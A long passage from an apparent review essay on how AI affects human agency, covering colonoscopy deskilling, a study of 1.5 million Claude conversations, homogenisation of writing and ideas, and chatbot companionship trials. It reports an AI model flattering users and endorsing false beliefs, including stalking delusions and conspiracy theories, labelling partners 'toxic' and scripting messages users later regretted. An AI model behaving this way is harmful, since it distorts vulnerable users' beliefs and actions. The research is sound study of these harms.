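Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, warns that differences between the patients may explain part of the fall. It isn't clear, for example, whether the patients examined without AI after the software arrived were chosen at random. The later group included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, which makes the fall more surprising. But the researchers did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. The number of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, hardly changed.

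*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence that doctors lose skill after using AI, and treats the Polish result as an early signal. In a later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped using it.

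The seven relatively inexperienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9% of examinations before they had AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the figures before and after were almost the same. The six experienced doctors started at 28.3% and ended at 27.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Of the 13 doctors, six did worse afterwards and five did better.

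The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors did their unassisted examinations in a period when they were also using AI, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may wear off once doctors stop using the software. The less experienced doctors may also have still been improving with practice, which could have hidden a loss. Three of them did no more than 25 examinations in the last phase, too few to reveal a small change.

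Even if the Polish result is right, patients may still be better off. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without it. A patient might therefore prefer a doctor who uses AI, even one whose unaided skill has slipped, as long as the software is working. But Budzyń and colleagues raise the possibility that some doctors in such trials did worse without AI because they had become used to it, which would make the software look more useful than it was. Zhou's hospital tried a similar system, found no significant benefit and did not continue with it.

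### When losing a skill matters

*Who's in Charge?*, by Mrinank Sharma, Miles McCain, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, argues that losing a skill is disempowering when people need it to see their situation accurately, judge it by their own values or act on those values. Losing a skill is not always disempowering, and the paper gives the example of navigating by the stars, which few people can do and hardly anyone with a satellite receiver misses.

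Sharma and colleagues take a similar view of deference. Children defer to their parents and patients to their doctors, usually with good reason. A doctor controls a patient's prescriptions and much of what the patient understands about the illness, so the doctor could always do some harm, but whether that happens depends on how the doctor behaves. The researchers therefore ask how deferring to AI affects a person. They use the term "situational disempowerment" for cases where an exchange with AI leads someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that are not their own, or act against their values.

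This definition sensibly avoids treating ordinary tools such as calculators as threats. But it concerns outcomes, and human agency is a capacity. The tenant who has an assistant answer the landlord's letters believes nothing false, and every reply says what the tenant would want. The tenant is therefore not situationally disempowered, despite no longer being able to judge the letters. Krook would already count that inability as a loss. On the narrower definition, it becomes a loss only if the assistant starts making mistakes or serving someone else, and by then the tenant may be unable to notice.

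### Evidence from 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues applied their definition to about 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, they used AI models to read the conversations. One model filtered out those very unlikely to be relevant, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for three kinds of distortion. The researchers saw the ratings and summaries of common patterns.

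They mostly measured potential, meaning whether a conversation was the kind that could disempower someone. For example, if a user describes vague symptoms and Claude confirms a rare disease without caveats, the conversation has severe potential to distort beliefs, even if the user ignores Claude and sees a doctor. The approximate rates below come from Anthropic's published summary of the study.

| What AI may distort | Example of severe potential | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
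|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | AI confirms a delusion or invents facts | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | A user systematically leaves moral judgments to AI | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | A user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 50 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

In some severe cases, Claude told users they were right to think relatives or intelligence services were stalking them. In others, it called a user's partner "toxic" or "narcissistic", or wrote romantic messages for users to send verbatim and advised how many hours to wait before sending them. Such conversations were more common when users were in distress or treated Claude as an authority. A few users called it "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions.

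The rates varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, though Anthropic's summary gives a figure nearer 9.5%. The rate was about 5% for health and for society and culture, and under 1% for software development. Because software makes up about 40% of Claude's use, the overall rates partly reflect how many programmers use it. A chatbot that people consult more about health and relationships could have higher rates, although other companies' models may respond differently.

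Some conversations contained signs that the harm had happened. Users sent messages Claude had written and came back to say "it wasn't me", or cut off a relative because of a conspiracy theory Claude had endorsed. The researchers found signs that people had adopted and acted on distorted beliefs in about 1 in 2,100 conversations, and signs of regretted or inauthentic actions in about 1 in 5,600. They found no such signs for value judgments. They consider these figures a probable minimum, because most people who regret taking a chatbot's advice don't go back and tell it.

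The true rates could also be lower, because even a small share of rating errors can inflate the count of a rare event. The AI models rated beliefs as being at severe risk in roughly 1,100 of the 1.5 million conversations. If they had wrongly given that rating to one harmless conversation in a thousand, those errors alone would have produced about 1,500 cases. The researchers compared the main model's ratings with human ones, and over 95% were within one level of each other. That check is too loose to rule out such an error rate, and the researchers warn against treating their figures as precise.

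If the rates are roughly right, many people could still be affected. Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort beliefs.

The study covers only Anthropic's product, and Sharma and McCain worked for Anthropic when they wrote it. Anthropic has an interest in reassuring results, though it also published unflattering ones. Douglas and Duvenaud helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, so they may have expected to find a problem. The team has released its instructions for rating conversations, so other companies could repeat the study on their own products.

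### Why users may not notice

The researchers tracked changes over time using more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. People were discussing sensitive subjects more often, but the share also rose within those subjects.

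The rise may reflect who rates conversations more than what AI does to people. Suppose 1,000 ratings include 50 worrying conversations and 400 complaints about broken code. If a better model eliminates 300 of those complaints, the worrying share goes from 5% to about 7%, although nobody has become more dependent on AI. Sharma and colleagues mention this possibility, and also that users may have become more willing to reveal their troubles. The rise roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but it was too gradual for the releases alone to explain it.

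Users gave above-average approval to conversations with moderate or severe potential for each of the three kinds of distortion. Approval fell below average when people showed signs of having acted against their values or adopted judgments that weren't theirs. But people who had apparently adopted false beliefs and acted on them still gave above-average approval and, like the Turkish pupils, had no way of seeing what had gone wrong.

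This matters commercially because companies use people's preferences to train their models. They often build a preference model, a program that predicts which answer people would like best, and train the chatbot to score well on it. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models on 360 invented conversations that invited Claude to take over the user's judgment. For each conversation, they generated up to 32 answers and kept the one the preference model scored highest. Picking answers this way did not make disempowering replies much more or less common.

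### Persuasion and manipulation

A chatbot can change someone's mind without weakening their judgment. Suppose it tells a woman that her pension fund charges 2% a year and a similar one charges 0.3%, and she checks the figures and switches. The chatbot could also have frightened her into switching by inventing a deadline. An experiment that measured only whether people changed their minds would not distinguish between the two conversations.

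The fees are a reason she can check and explain to someone else, but the deadline persuades her only until she discovers that it is false. Researchers measuring manipulation therefore have to check whether the AI's claims were true, and whether people still agree once they learn how it persuaded them. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion concerns people acting against their own interests, and a high persuasion score doesn't show that they did.

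AI can influence people without giving them an argument. *Who's in Charge?* cites a 2023 experiment in which Jakesch and colleagues had people write with help from a language model whose suggestions favoured one opinion, and the opinions expressed in the texts shifted. Someone who accepts a suggested phrase is given no reasons to weigh, and may not notice that the phrase favours one side.

AI can also mislead people by agreeing with them. Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that a flattering chatbot made people less willing to patch up a real quarrel. In the Claude conversations, Claude most often distorted users' beliefs by endorsing what they already thought, and rarely by outright invention. Users usually asked for this, with questions such as "am I wrong?", and seldom objected to the reply.

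Anthropic concludes that people mostly give up their judgment voluntarily and that Claude goes along with it. This fits the evidence, though it also suits a company that would prefer not to be held responsible. A company can still design a chatbot to ask what the user thinks before it takes sides. HumanAgencyBench, a 2025 test by Sturgeon and colleagues, measures how often AI assistants behave in ways that support human agency. It could help buyers compare products, though the effect on people also depends on how they use the replies.

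### People who gain agency from AI

Taking a tool away is an unfair test for some people. A blind man who uses a chatbot to read his post does badly without it, just as a wheelchair user does badly without the chair. The right comparison is with his life before the chatbot, when he had to wait for a neighbour to read him a letter from the bank. By that comparison, AI has given him more privacy and more control over his own affairs.

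The same reasoning applies to people who could never afford expert advice. A tenant who once paid rent increases without question may now ask a chatbot whether an increase is legal. The tenant never had the ability to judge this, and so has not lost it. The new ability depends on a company that can raise its price or change its product, which is a reason to want alternatives, but this hardly makes the tenant worse off than before.

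Some evidence supports this more hopeful view. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps while they had AI. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* reports on disadvantaged students who received AI-supported mentoring. The system could not give them answers and focused on strategy and reflection. The researchers conclude that AI used this way can help students manage their own learning. That fits the results for GPT Tutor and for people who asked for hints.

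Easy access to advice doesn't guarantee that it helps. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained conversations with AI, and neither found a clear long-term benefit to well-being. In one, by Luettgau and colleagues, people readily followed the AI's personal advice.

Nobody has yet measured gains and losses on the same scale. Sharma and colleagues expect AI to empower people greatly in many cases, but they did not count those cases. A conversation with no potential for disempowerment may have helped the user a great deal or only with something minor, such as converting a recipe to grams. Their figures therefore can't show whether Claude increases or reduces its users' agency overall.

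### From individuals to societies

These studies measure judgment, but human agency also includes influence over outcomes, which experiments on fractions or polyps can't measure. A transcript may show that a woman let Claude write her objection to a building project, but not whether the council would have changed its plans if she had written it herself. How groups make decisions when many members rely on AI is a separate problem.

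Researchers also can't simply add up the effects on individuals, because a society can keep an ability that most of its members have lost. Most people in rich countries couldn't grow enough food to live on, but they eat well because some people still can. Likewise, a country might manage even if many citizens can't check an AI's legal advice, as long as enough independent lawyers can and people have some way of hearing from them.

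A society can also lose a skill even if no individual loses it. The experienced Norwegian doctors could still find polyps without AI, but they will eventually retire, and their successors may never learn to search without it. A study that tests the same doctors before and after they start using AI would not detect this loss, because none of them would get worse. Every doctor in the Norwegian trial had done at least 100 colonoscopies before it began, so the trial could not show what happens to doctors who train with AI from the start.

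## Whether AI narrows the range of ideas and cultures

Variety is a property of a group, so it can shrink even as each member's work improves. Suppose five people each write a short story. A reader marks each story out of 10 for quality and rates its mood from 0 (pure comedy) to 100 (pure tragedy). The writers then revise their stories with the same AI model, which polishes the prose and moves each story's mood halfway towards 50.

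| Writer | Quality alone | Quality with AI | Mood alone | Mood with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 7 | 10 | 30 |
| Ben | 6 | 7 | 30 | 40 |
| Chloe | 4 | 6 | 50 | 50 |
| Dev | 7 | 8 | 70 | 60 |
| Ewa | 5 | 7 | 90 | 70 |

All five stories improve, and the average mark rises from 5.4 to 7, but the average difference in mood between two stories falls from 40 points to 20. None of the writers could detect the narrowing from their own story. It doesn't hurt a reader who wants one good story, who benefits from the higher quality, but a reader who wants both a farce and a tragedy is worse off.

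### How ideas could converge

Different language models learn from similar text, much of it from the public internet. Peterson (2024) notes in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* that they tend to produce what is typical of that text. This is usually helpful. For example, someone who asks how to boil an egg wants the ordinary method.

Tuning can narrow the output further. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended requests. People often liked different answers about equally, and preference models matched people's average ratings less well on those answers. Part of that drop is statistical, because correlations shrink when answers differ little in quality. Still, if a preference model scores one of two equally popular wedding toasts higher, training will teach the chatbot to favour that toast.

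If a million people ask a few chatbots for a wedding toast and say little about the couple, they will get a million fairly typical toasts. They could describe the couple in detail, but that takes effort. *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (2023) models this trade-off over many rounds and shows that the result depends on how much effort each round takes. From the same starting point, one sequence of effort levels restores diversity and another eliminates it.

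AI output can also become training data for later models. In one experiment, Shumailov and colleagues trained each new model on text written by the previous one. Rare content disappears first, and the text can eventually become nonsense. By the ninth generation, a passage about English church towers had become a list of differently coloured jackrabbits. Under some conditions, developers can avoid this by keeping enough human writing in the training data.

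AI output can get back into chatbots faster through web search, which requires no new training. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then writes an article from its list. A chatbot that searches the web for the same topic may later use that article as a source. Software that detects AI writing wouldn't help, because a person wrote every word. Writers also copied one another when they all relied on Google's top results, but AI makes such articles much cheaper to produce.

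### How similar the models' answers are

Jiang and colleagues put 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations to more than 70 models, and reported results for 25 of the models in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times. The researchers used software to score how similar pairs of answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8.

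Different models also gave similar answers, with average scores between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from Alibaba's Qwen family wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." Models from the same family might be expected to resemble each other, but the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o also used some of the same phrases to advertise phone cases.

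A score of 0.8 means little without a comparison. Jiang and colleagues mention that answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, but only as a guide to the scale. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They paired answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8.

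Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same question, but not all of it, because the pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas.

The two teams also disagree about how models answer when asked for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues saw two main groups of answers, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues labelled 2,150 answers that the first team had shared with them and found a river in 90% and weaving in only 3%. The answers were therefore even more concentrated than two main groups would suggest, but they also included many rare alternatives, which shows that the models can produce other metaphors.

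Neither team knows how varied people's own answers would be. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models may be reproducing a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but did not use them because they suspected that AI had written most of them. Researchers may already have trouble collecting writing that people produced without AI.

The trend is also unclear, because models may be improving while still offering a narrower range of ideas than the sources they replace. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) found that newer models generally gave a wider range of information than older ones, but every AI system it tested offered less variety than a basic web search. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, found that leading models still often gave the same few standard answers to questions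 with many valid answers.

### What happens when people write with AI

Doshi and Hauser published the best-known early experiment on this question in 2024. According to *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), writers who could see AI-generated ideas wrote better stories, but their stories were more alike. The same review describes two similar results. Padmakumar and He found that argumentative essays varied less when people wrote them with a model tuned to follow instructions. Anderson and colleagues found that people who brainstormed with a language model felt more productive, but their ideas were more alike across the group.

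Such convergence may also favour one culture over another. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports an experiment with 60 Indians and 58 Americans recruited online. Everyone wrote in English about a favourite food, a celebrity and a festival, and wrote an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. About half received suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed, which they could accept by pressing a key.

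The average similarity between Indian and American essays was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it. The Indian writers moved towards the Americans' usual style more than the Americans moved towards theirs. The researchers also trained a program to guess a writer's country. Its accuracy fell from 91% to 84% when the writers had AI. On the emails alone, it fell from 83% to 60%, and always guessing "Indian" would have been right for about 55% of the AI-assisted emails.

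The AI always suggested pizza or sushi as the first food and Christmas as the first festival. Most Indian writers ignored these suggestions and wrote about what they liked, but their wording still changed. One person who wrote without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi at Diwali and lighting earthen lamps. Another, who wrote with AI, described sweets, family gatherings and a time of "happiness and warmth".

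The study's statistical tests probably overstate its certainty. They treat thousands of pairs of essays as separate evidence, although the pairs come from only 118 people and each essay appears in many pairs. The direction of the change is plausible, but its size could be quite different in a larger study. Participants also couldn't ask the AI for Indian examples, as they could have with a chatbot.

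One result shows why homogenisation has to be measured across a group. AI increased the variety of words within the Indian writers' essays, which had used a narrower range of words than the Americans' essays. Measuring each essay separately would have shown this increase, but not that the difference between the two groups had almost disappeared.

Studies of published writing suggest that something similar happens outside experiments. Sourati and colleagues analysed 880,000 texts and found that AI made them more uniform and less complex while leaving their main content the same. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) found that traces of researchers' first languages in their English abstracts grew weaker after chatbots became common. The traces faded much more when one AI model rewrote all the abstracts. The paper treats that result as an upper limit on the present effect, because real authors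 use AI selectively or not at all.

Field studies can't easily separate the effects of AI from those of other changes, such as a journal hiring new editors or a field attracting authors from different countries. They also can't easily divide documents into human and AI writing, because people mostly use AI to improve their own text, as *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) points out. One paragraph of an article may be untouched and the next heavily revised.

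Yakura and colleagues (2024) found that some words chatbots favour, such as "delve", became more common in academic talks on YouTube after ChatGPT's release. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) tracks similar changes in news writing. These changes show that AI can influence how people express themselves, but people who use the same words may still hold different views.

### When AI increases variety

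AI can also make a group's ideas more varied. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2024) asked 844 volunteers to think of creative uses for everyday objects such as a tyre or a shoe. Each person first saw six examples. In the control group, all six came from earlier participants, while in the other groups ChatGPT had written some. Each person's answer then became an example for the next few people, so ideas could spread from person to person.

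People who saw many AI ideas produced a more varied set of answers than the control group, whether or not they knew the ideas came from AI, but their answers weren't more creative on average. The control group's answers became more alike over time, apparently because people were copying one another. The researchers suggest that AI ideas interrupted this by giving people something new to react to.

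This result contradicts the story experiment less directly than it may seem to. The volunteers only saw AI ideas among human ones, while people who use AI to write usually ask for help and build on the reply. The control group also had an unusually narrow source of inspiration, since its members saw only a few recent ideas from people doing the same task. A group that already reads widely might gain less. The experiment used GPT-3.5, an old model, and measured a single creative task. Still, it is good evidence that AI's effect on variety isn't fixed and depends partly on what AI replaces.

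How much AI narrows the range of ideas also depends on how people instruct the model. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors on 12 subjects, then repeated the request with changes such as telling the model it was a poet known for startling images. With the most effective wordings, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. However, the number of distinct ideas didn't clearly rise, and many more answers were hard to classify. The researchers didn't test whether the stranger metaphors were good.

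A company could build such instructions into its chatbot so that users wouldn't need to know about them. Jiang and colleagues think companies should also train models to give varied answers by default. This may be worth doing, but these experiments don't show whether it would preserve variety among people who use the same few products for years.

AI could help or harm small languages. In June 2024 Google used AI to add 110 languages to its translation service, including Manx, whose last native speaker died in 1974. A learner can now get a rough translation instantly, and a playwright could subtitle a Manx play for almost nothing. Speakers of small languages have rarely been able to pay for much translation or film-making, so cheaper production may help them more than it helps English speakers.

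But a small language also has less text to outweigh mistakes. If machine translation supplied most of the Manx on the internet, later models would learn its errors, and so might students. *What and Whose Knowledge?* found that even on topics specific to a country, the knowledge in AI models reflects English sources more than local-language ones. A chatbot could therefore speak a language fluently while describing its speakers' lives as foreigners see them. To say which effect is larger, researchers would have to measure whether people use a language more, and for what.

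### Peterson's model of knowledge collapse

Peterson defines knowledge collapse as a progressive narrowing of the information available to people. It differs from the collapse of AI models trained on their own output, because people can choose where to look. His model examines when they would choose badly:

1. Knowledge of a subject has a wide spread, with common ideas in the middle and unusual ones at the edges.
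2. Each person can pay the full cost of searching the whole spread, or pay less for AI help that draws from nearer the middle.
3. What a person finds adds to public knowledge, so others benefit when someone finds an unusual idea.
4. If people underestimate the value of unusual ideas, they choose the cheaper source. Those ideas then become less visible, which gives the next people less reason to look for them.

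A gardener in a cold valley might ask a chatbot which apple tree to plant, and it recommends a popular variety. An elderly neighbour knows of an obscure one that survives the local frosts, but visiting him takes an afternoon. Skipping the visit saves each gardener time, but if they all skip it, nobody will know about the hardier apple after the neighbour dies.

In the default version of Peterson's model, making AI 20% cheaper leaves public beliefs 2.3 times as far from the truth. This distance measures how much knowledge the public's picture leaves out, not how many falsehoods people believe. The figure depends on the settings Peterson chose, so it isn't a forecast. People in the model may also prevent the collapse if they know enough about what they are missing to look for it.

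The fear is old. Peterson mentions a dialogue in which Plato considers whether reading would harm people's memory, and a twelfth-century Chinese scholar who blamed books for a decline in learning. Books did make some skills rarer, but they preserved far more knowledge than anyone could memorise. But useful knowledge can also disappear. Peterson points out that people lost the Roman recipe for concrete and have still not fully rediscovered why it lasts so long.

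*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a newer model in which accurate advice causes the damage. People who work out a problem for themselves learn about their own situation and also add a little to what everyone knows. If AI gives each person good enough advice, they may stop making the effort, and the shared knowledge fades. For example, a gardener who follows AI advice may get a healthy tree but learn nothing about frost to tell the neighbours.

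This happens only if AI is accurate enough and people readily reduce their effort in response. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) objects that nobody has measured the second condition for this model. It also argues that the model's assumption that AI cannot create general knowledge is becoming harder to defend. The assumption is easier to defend for local knowledge, such as knowledge of frost in one valley, because somebody has to observe the frost.

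The model implies that slightly less accurate AI could leave people better off in the long run. That policy is unlikely to work, because customers would choose a competitor's better product. Acemoglu and colleagues find a more practical remedy, which is to improve how people share what they learn. In the valley, a gardening club that kept records of its trees would help even if every member also used a chatbot.

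### How false beliefs could become locked in

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, describe how a population could lose variety by becoming certain of something false. Suppose 100 villagers and an AI adviser want to know the depth of a lake:

1. Each villager measures the lake repeatedly, with small random errors.
2. The villagers tell the AI their estimates and how confident they are, and it combines them.
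3. The AI reports the result. The villagers treat it as independent evidence, although it contains their own earlier measurements.
4. They become more confident and report back to the AI, which counts the same evidence again.

The outcome depends on how much the AI and the villagers trust each other's estimates. Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each villager's estimate, and λ₂ the weight each villager gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's estimate as much as one's own, and 0 means ignoring it. If the number of villagers × λ₁ × λ₂ is greater than 1, the recycled confidence grows faster than new measurements can correct it, and the group almost certainly never settles on the right depth.

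With 100 villagers and weights of 0.05, the product is 0.25, and the villagers eventually find the truth. With weights of 0.2, it is 4, and they become confident of a wrong answer. The product reaches the threshold of 1 at weights of only 0.1, so in this model a group could go wrong even if everyone heavily discounted what they heard.

The model leaves out several things that would help prevent lock-in. The villagers never talk to one another or realise that the AI is repeating them, and the AI never checks a map. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking and AI's independent abilities could prevent lock-in. They also note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as the group grows. Without that adjustment, any chatbot with a hundred million users would pass the threshold at very low levels of trust.

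The researchers then simulated the process with 100 copies of a small GPT model, which discussed political and social questions with another copy acting as an "authority". On all four questions, the copies' opinions converged near one extreme. This shows that the process can happen among language models, but the researchers had told the copies how much to trust the authority. People are also less alike than 100 copies of one model, and their friends, experiences and grudges may pull them in other directions.

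Qiu and colleagues analysed about a year of conversations on a website that gave access to ChatGPT's models. The variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in users' messages fell over time among those using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5. The trend also turned downwards when the website switched to newer versions of the models, which fits the hypothesis that AI repeats people's opinions back to them.

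But when the researchers followed the most active users and allowed for other influences, only two of their six measures fell by a statistically significant amount. They don't know why variety dropped after the updates, and they call their evidence preliminary. People might use a newer model for different tasks. The messages also show only what people discussed with a chatbot, and someone can ask about fewer moral questions without changing any moral belief.

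### Whether people would come to think and live alike

People can write more alike without thinking more alike. A thousand tenants who use the same chatbot to complain about damp may send nearly identical letters but still have different homes, opinions and plans. The Indian writer whose essay made Diwali sound like any family holiday presumably still celebrated it as before. Sourati and colleagues found that AI changed style much more than content, which also suggests that its effect on ideas may be limited.

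*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports randomised trials in which AI help made people's writing more alike and also influenced the views and judgments they expressed. This agrees with the earlier finding by Jakesch and colleagues about opinionated writing assistants. However, people may not sincerely hold the views they express, so researchers would learn more by asking them the same questions weeks later, in private and without AI.

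*Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) suggests another way AI text could change what people believe. It argues that uniform output does little harm in itself, but that chatbots are becoming an easier source of information than the alternatives. Subjects that chatbots seldom mention may then seem unimportant to the public and eventually to politicians. This could happen even if every answer were true. For example, a chatbot that always discussed housing in terms of interest rates might leave few people thinking about who owns the land.

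Ways of life depend less on text than opinions do, because work, money, climate, family and law also shape them. None of the experiments measured whether AI changed how people cook, worship or bring up children, and a few hours with a writing tool could hardly change those habits. Kulveit and colleagues fear that machines will take over the spread of culture, but over a much longer period. The evidence so far supports the narrower claim that AI can make people's writing, and sometimes the ideas in it, more alike.

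### Why variety matters

Variety helps a group catch mistakes. Suppose three doctors each misread 10% of scans, and their mistakes are independent. If they vote, the majority will be wrong 2.8% of the time. Then suppose all three follow the same AI program, which misreads 5%. Each doctor now makes half as many mistakes, but they all make the same ones, so the majority is wrong 5% of the time, more often than before.

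The hospital could avoid this by asking the doctors to record their own judgment before they see the AI's. Using three different AI programs would also help, but only if the programs made different mistakes. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) argues for keeping a variety of models. Jiang and colleagues found similarities between different companies' models, which suggests that buying from several companies may provide less variety than expected.

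Copying also works only while somebody checks that the copied information is still right. Anthropologists call a version of this problem Rogers' paradox. Learning from others takes little effort, but if too many people copy, the group's information goes out of date, and the group ends up no better off than if nobody had copied. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation by Collins and colleagues in which people could also copy from an AI. The paradox persisted unless people who had copied something that didn't work could go back and learn for themselves. People can override the AI in this way only if they keep enough skill to do so.

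More variety isn't always better. Hospitals want staff to write doses the same way, and pilots are safer because they all use the same terms. Variety is most useful when people don't know the right answer or when there is no single right answer.

Many people also value variety for its own sake, as UNESCO's convention does for cultural expressions. A prayer, a joke or a way of cooking rice can matter greatly to the people who share it even if it never corrects anyone's mistake. But those people don't owe it to outsiders to remain different. An Indian employee has every right to sound American in an email to an American boss if he wants to. It is harder to defend a tool that makes his writing sound American, one suggested phrase at a time, when he hasn't noticed that he had a choice.

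## Whether AI weakens ties between people

A town could keep its dialect, festivals and political quarrels while its people saw less of one another. AI might weaken ties between people in three ways. People may talk to a chatbot instead of a friend. They may stop asking one another for help and information, and so lose a reason to be in touch. They may also come to doubt whether strangers who contact them online are human. Researchers have run large randomised trials only on the use of chatbots for company, so the evidence on the other two is weaker.

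### Chatbots as company

Many people already use AI for companionship. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) reports a May survey in which 27% of American adult internet users had used a chatbot for some kind of companionship in the previous six months. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed about 2,000 British adults before a trial and found that a third had done so in the past year, mostly with general-purpose products such as ChatGPT. The question therefore extends beyond apps sold as companions.

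*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that chatbots relieve loneliness. The researchers asked people how lonely they felt just before and just after they talked to an AI companion, talked to a person, watched YouTube videos or did nothing. The companion reduced loneliness about as much as the person did, and more than the videos. A 15-minute conversation was enough, according to Knowledge at Wharton, and a friendly, empathetic chatbot reduced loneliness much more than one that was merely helpful. But the human partner was a stranger, so the result doesn't show that a chatbot relieves loneliness as well as a friend does.

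In another experiment, people talked to the chatbot every day for a week. The 2024 paper concludes that this "consistently reduces loneliness", but a later abstract of *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* more cautiously describes "momentary reductions in loneliness after use". The difference matters because someone can feel better after every conversation without becoming less lonely from one week to the next.

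Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues measured that longer effect in a two-week trial with 296 first-year students, described in UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Some students chatted every day with "Sam", a chatbot the researchers had designed as an ideal supportive friend. Others texted a fellow student they didn't know, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Sam improved students' mood more than the journal did, but only the students who texted a person were less lonely at the end. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) points out that the human pairs had met briefly beforehand, which may have given them an advantage.

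The chatbot Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to respond with empathy to a person. Li suggests that people need to give support as well as receive it, and that with a chatbot "you never have the chance to give something back".

Three trials have followed people for about a month. In one, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to nine versions of daily chatbot use. Each version paired text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice with personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. The researchers found no significant effect of the assigned version on loneliness, time with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use. An earlier version of the paper, which people still quote, reported some differences.

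Everyone in that trial used a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one is better or worse than not using one. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse results on all four measures. The trial was randomised, but the researchers didn't assign how long people talked, so this result is a correlation, and lonely people may simply talk to chatbots more.

Kirk and colleagues varied how much the AI acted like a friend. They adjusted the internal workings of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to produce five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and showed interest in the user's life. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The table gives the difference between the warm and cold versions in points on a 100-point scale, except in the last two rows, which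 use standard deviations (SD).

| Outcome | Effect of a warm version compared with a cold one |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was in the first conversation | +11 |
| How engaging it was in the twentieth | +4 |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Wanting AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing the AI as a friend and not a tool | +14.5 |
| Emotional health after a month | 0.00 SD (range −0.05 to 0.05) |
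| Social health after a month | +0.04 SD (range −0.02 to 0.10) |

Social health here combines how lonely people are with how connected they are to family and friends. Warmth made people more attached to the AI but brought no detectable benefit to their lives outside the conversations. People were most drawn to the moderately warm versions, and the typical model that companies released in 2025 was almost as warm.

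Kirk and colleagues also report that 23% of participants grew sadder about the conversations ending even as they came to like the AI less, which they call a sign of dependency. They estimate that a warm AI produces one extra case for every 23 people who use it instead of a cold one. "Dependency" is a strong word, since the evidence is a change in people's ratings over a month, not any sign that they couldn't stop.

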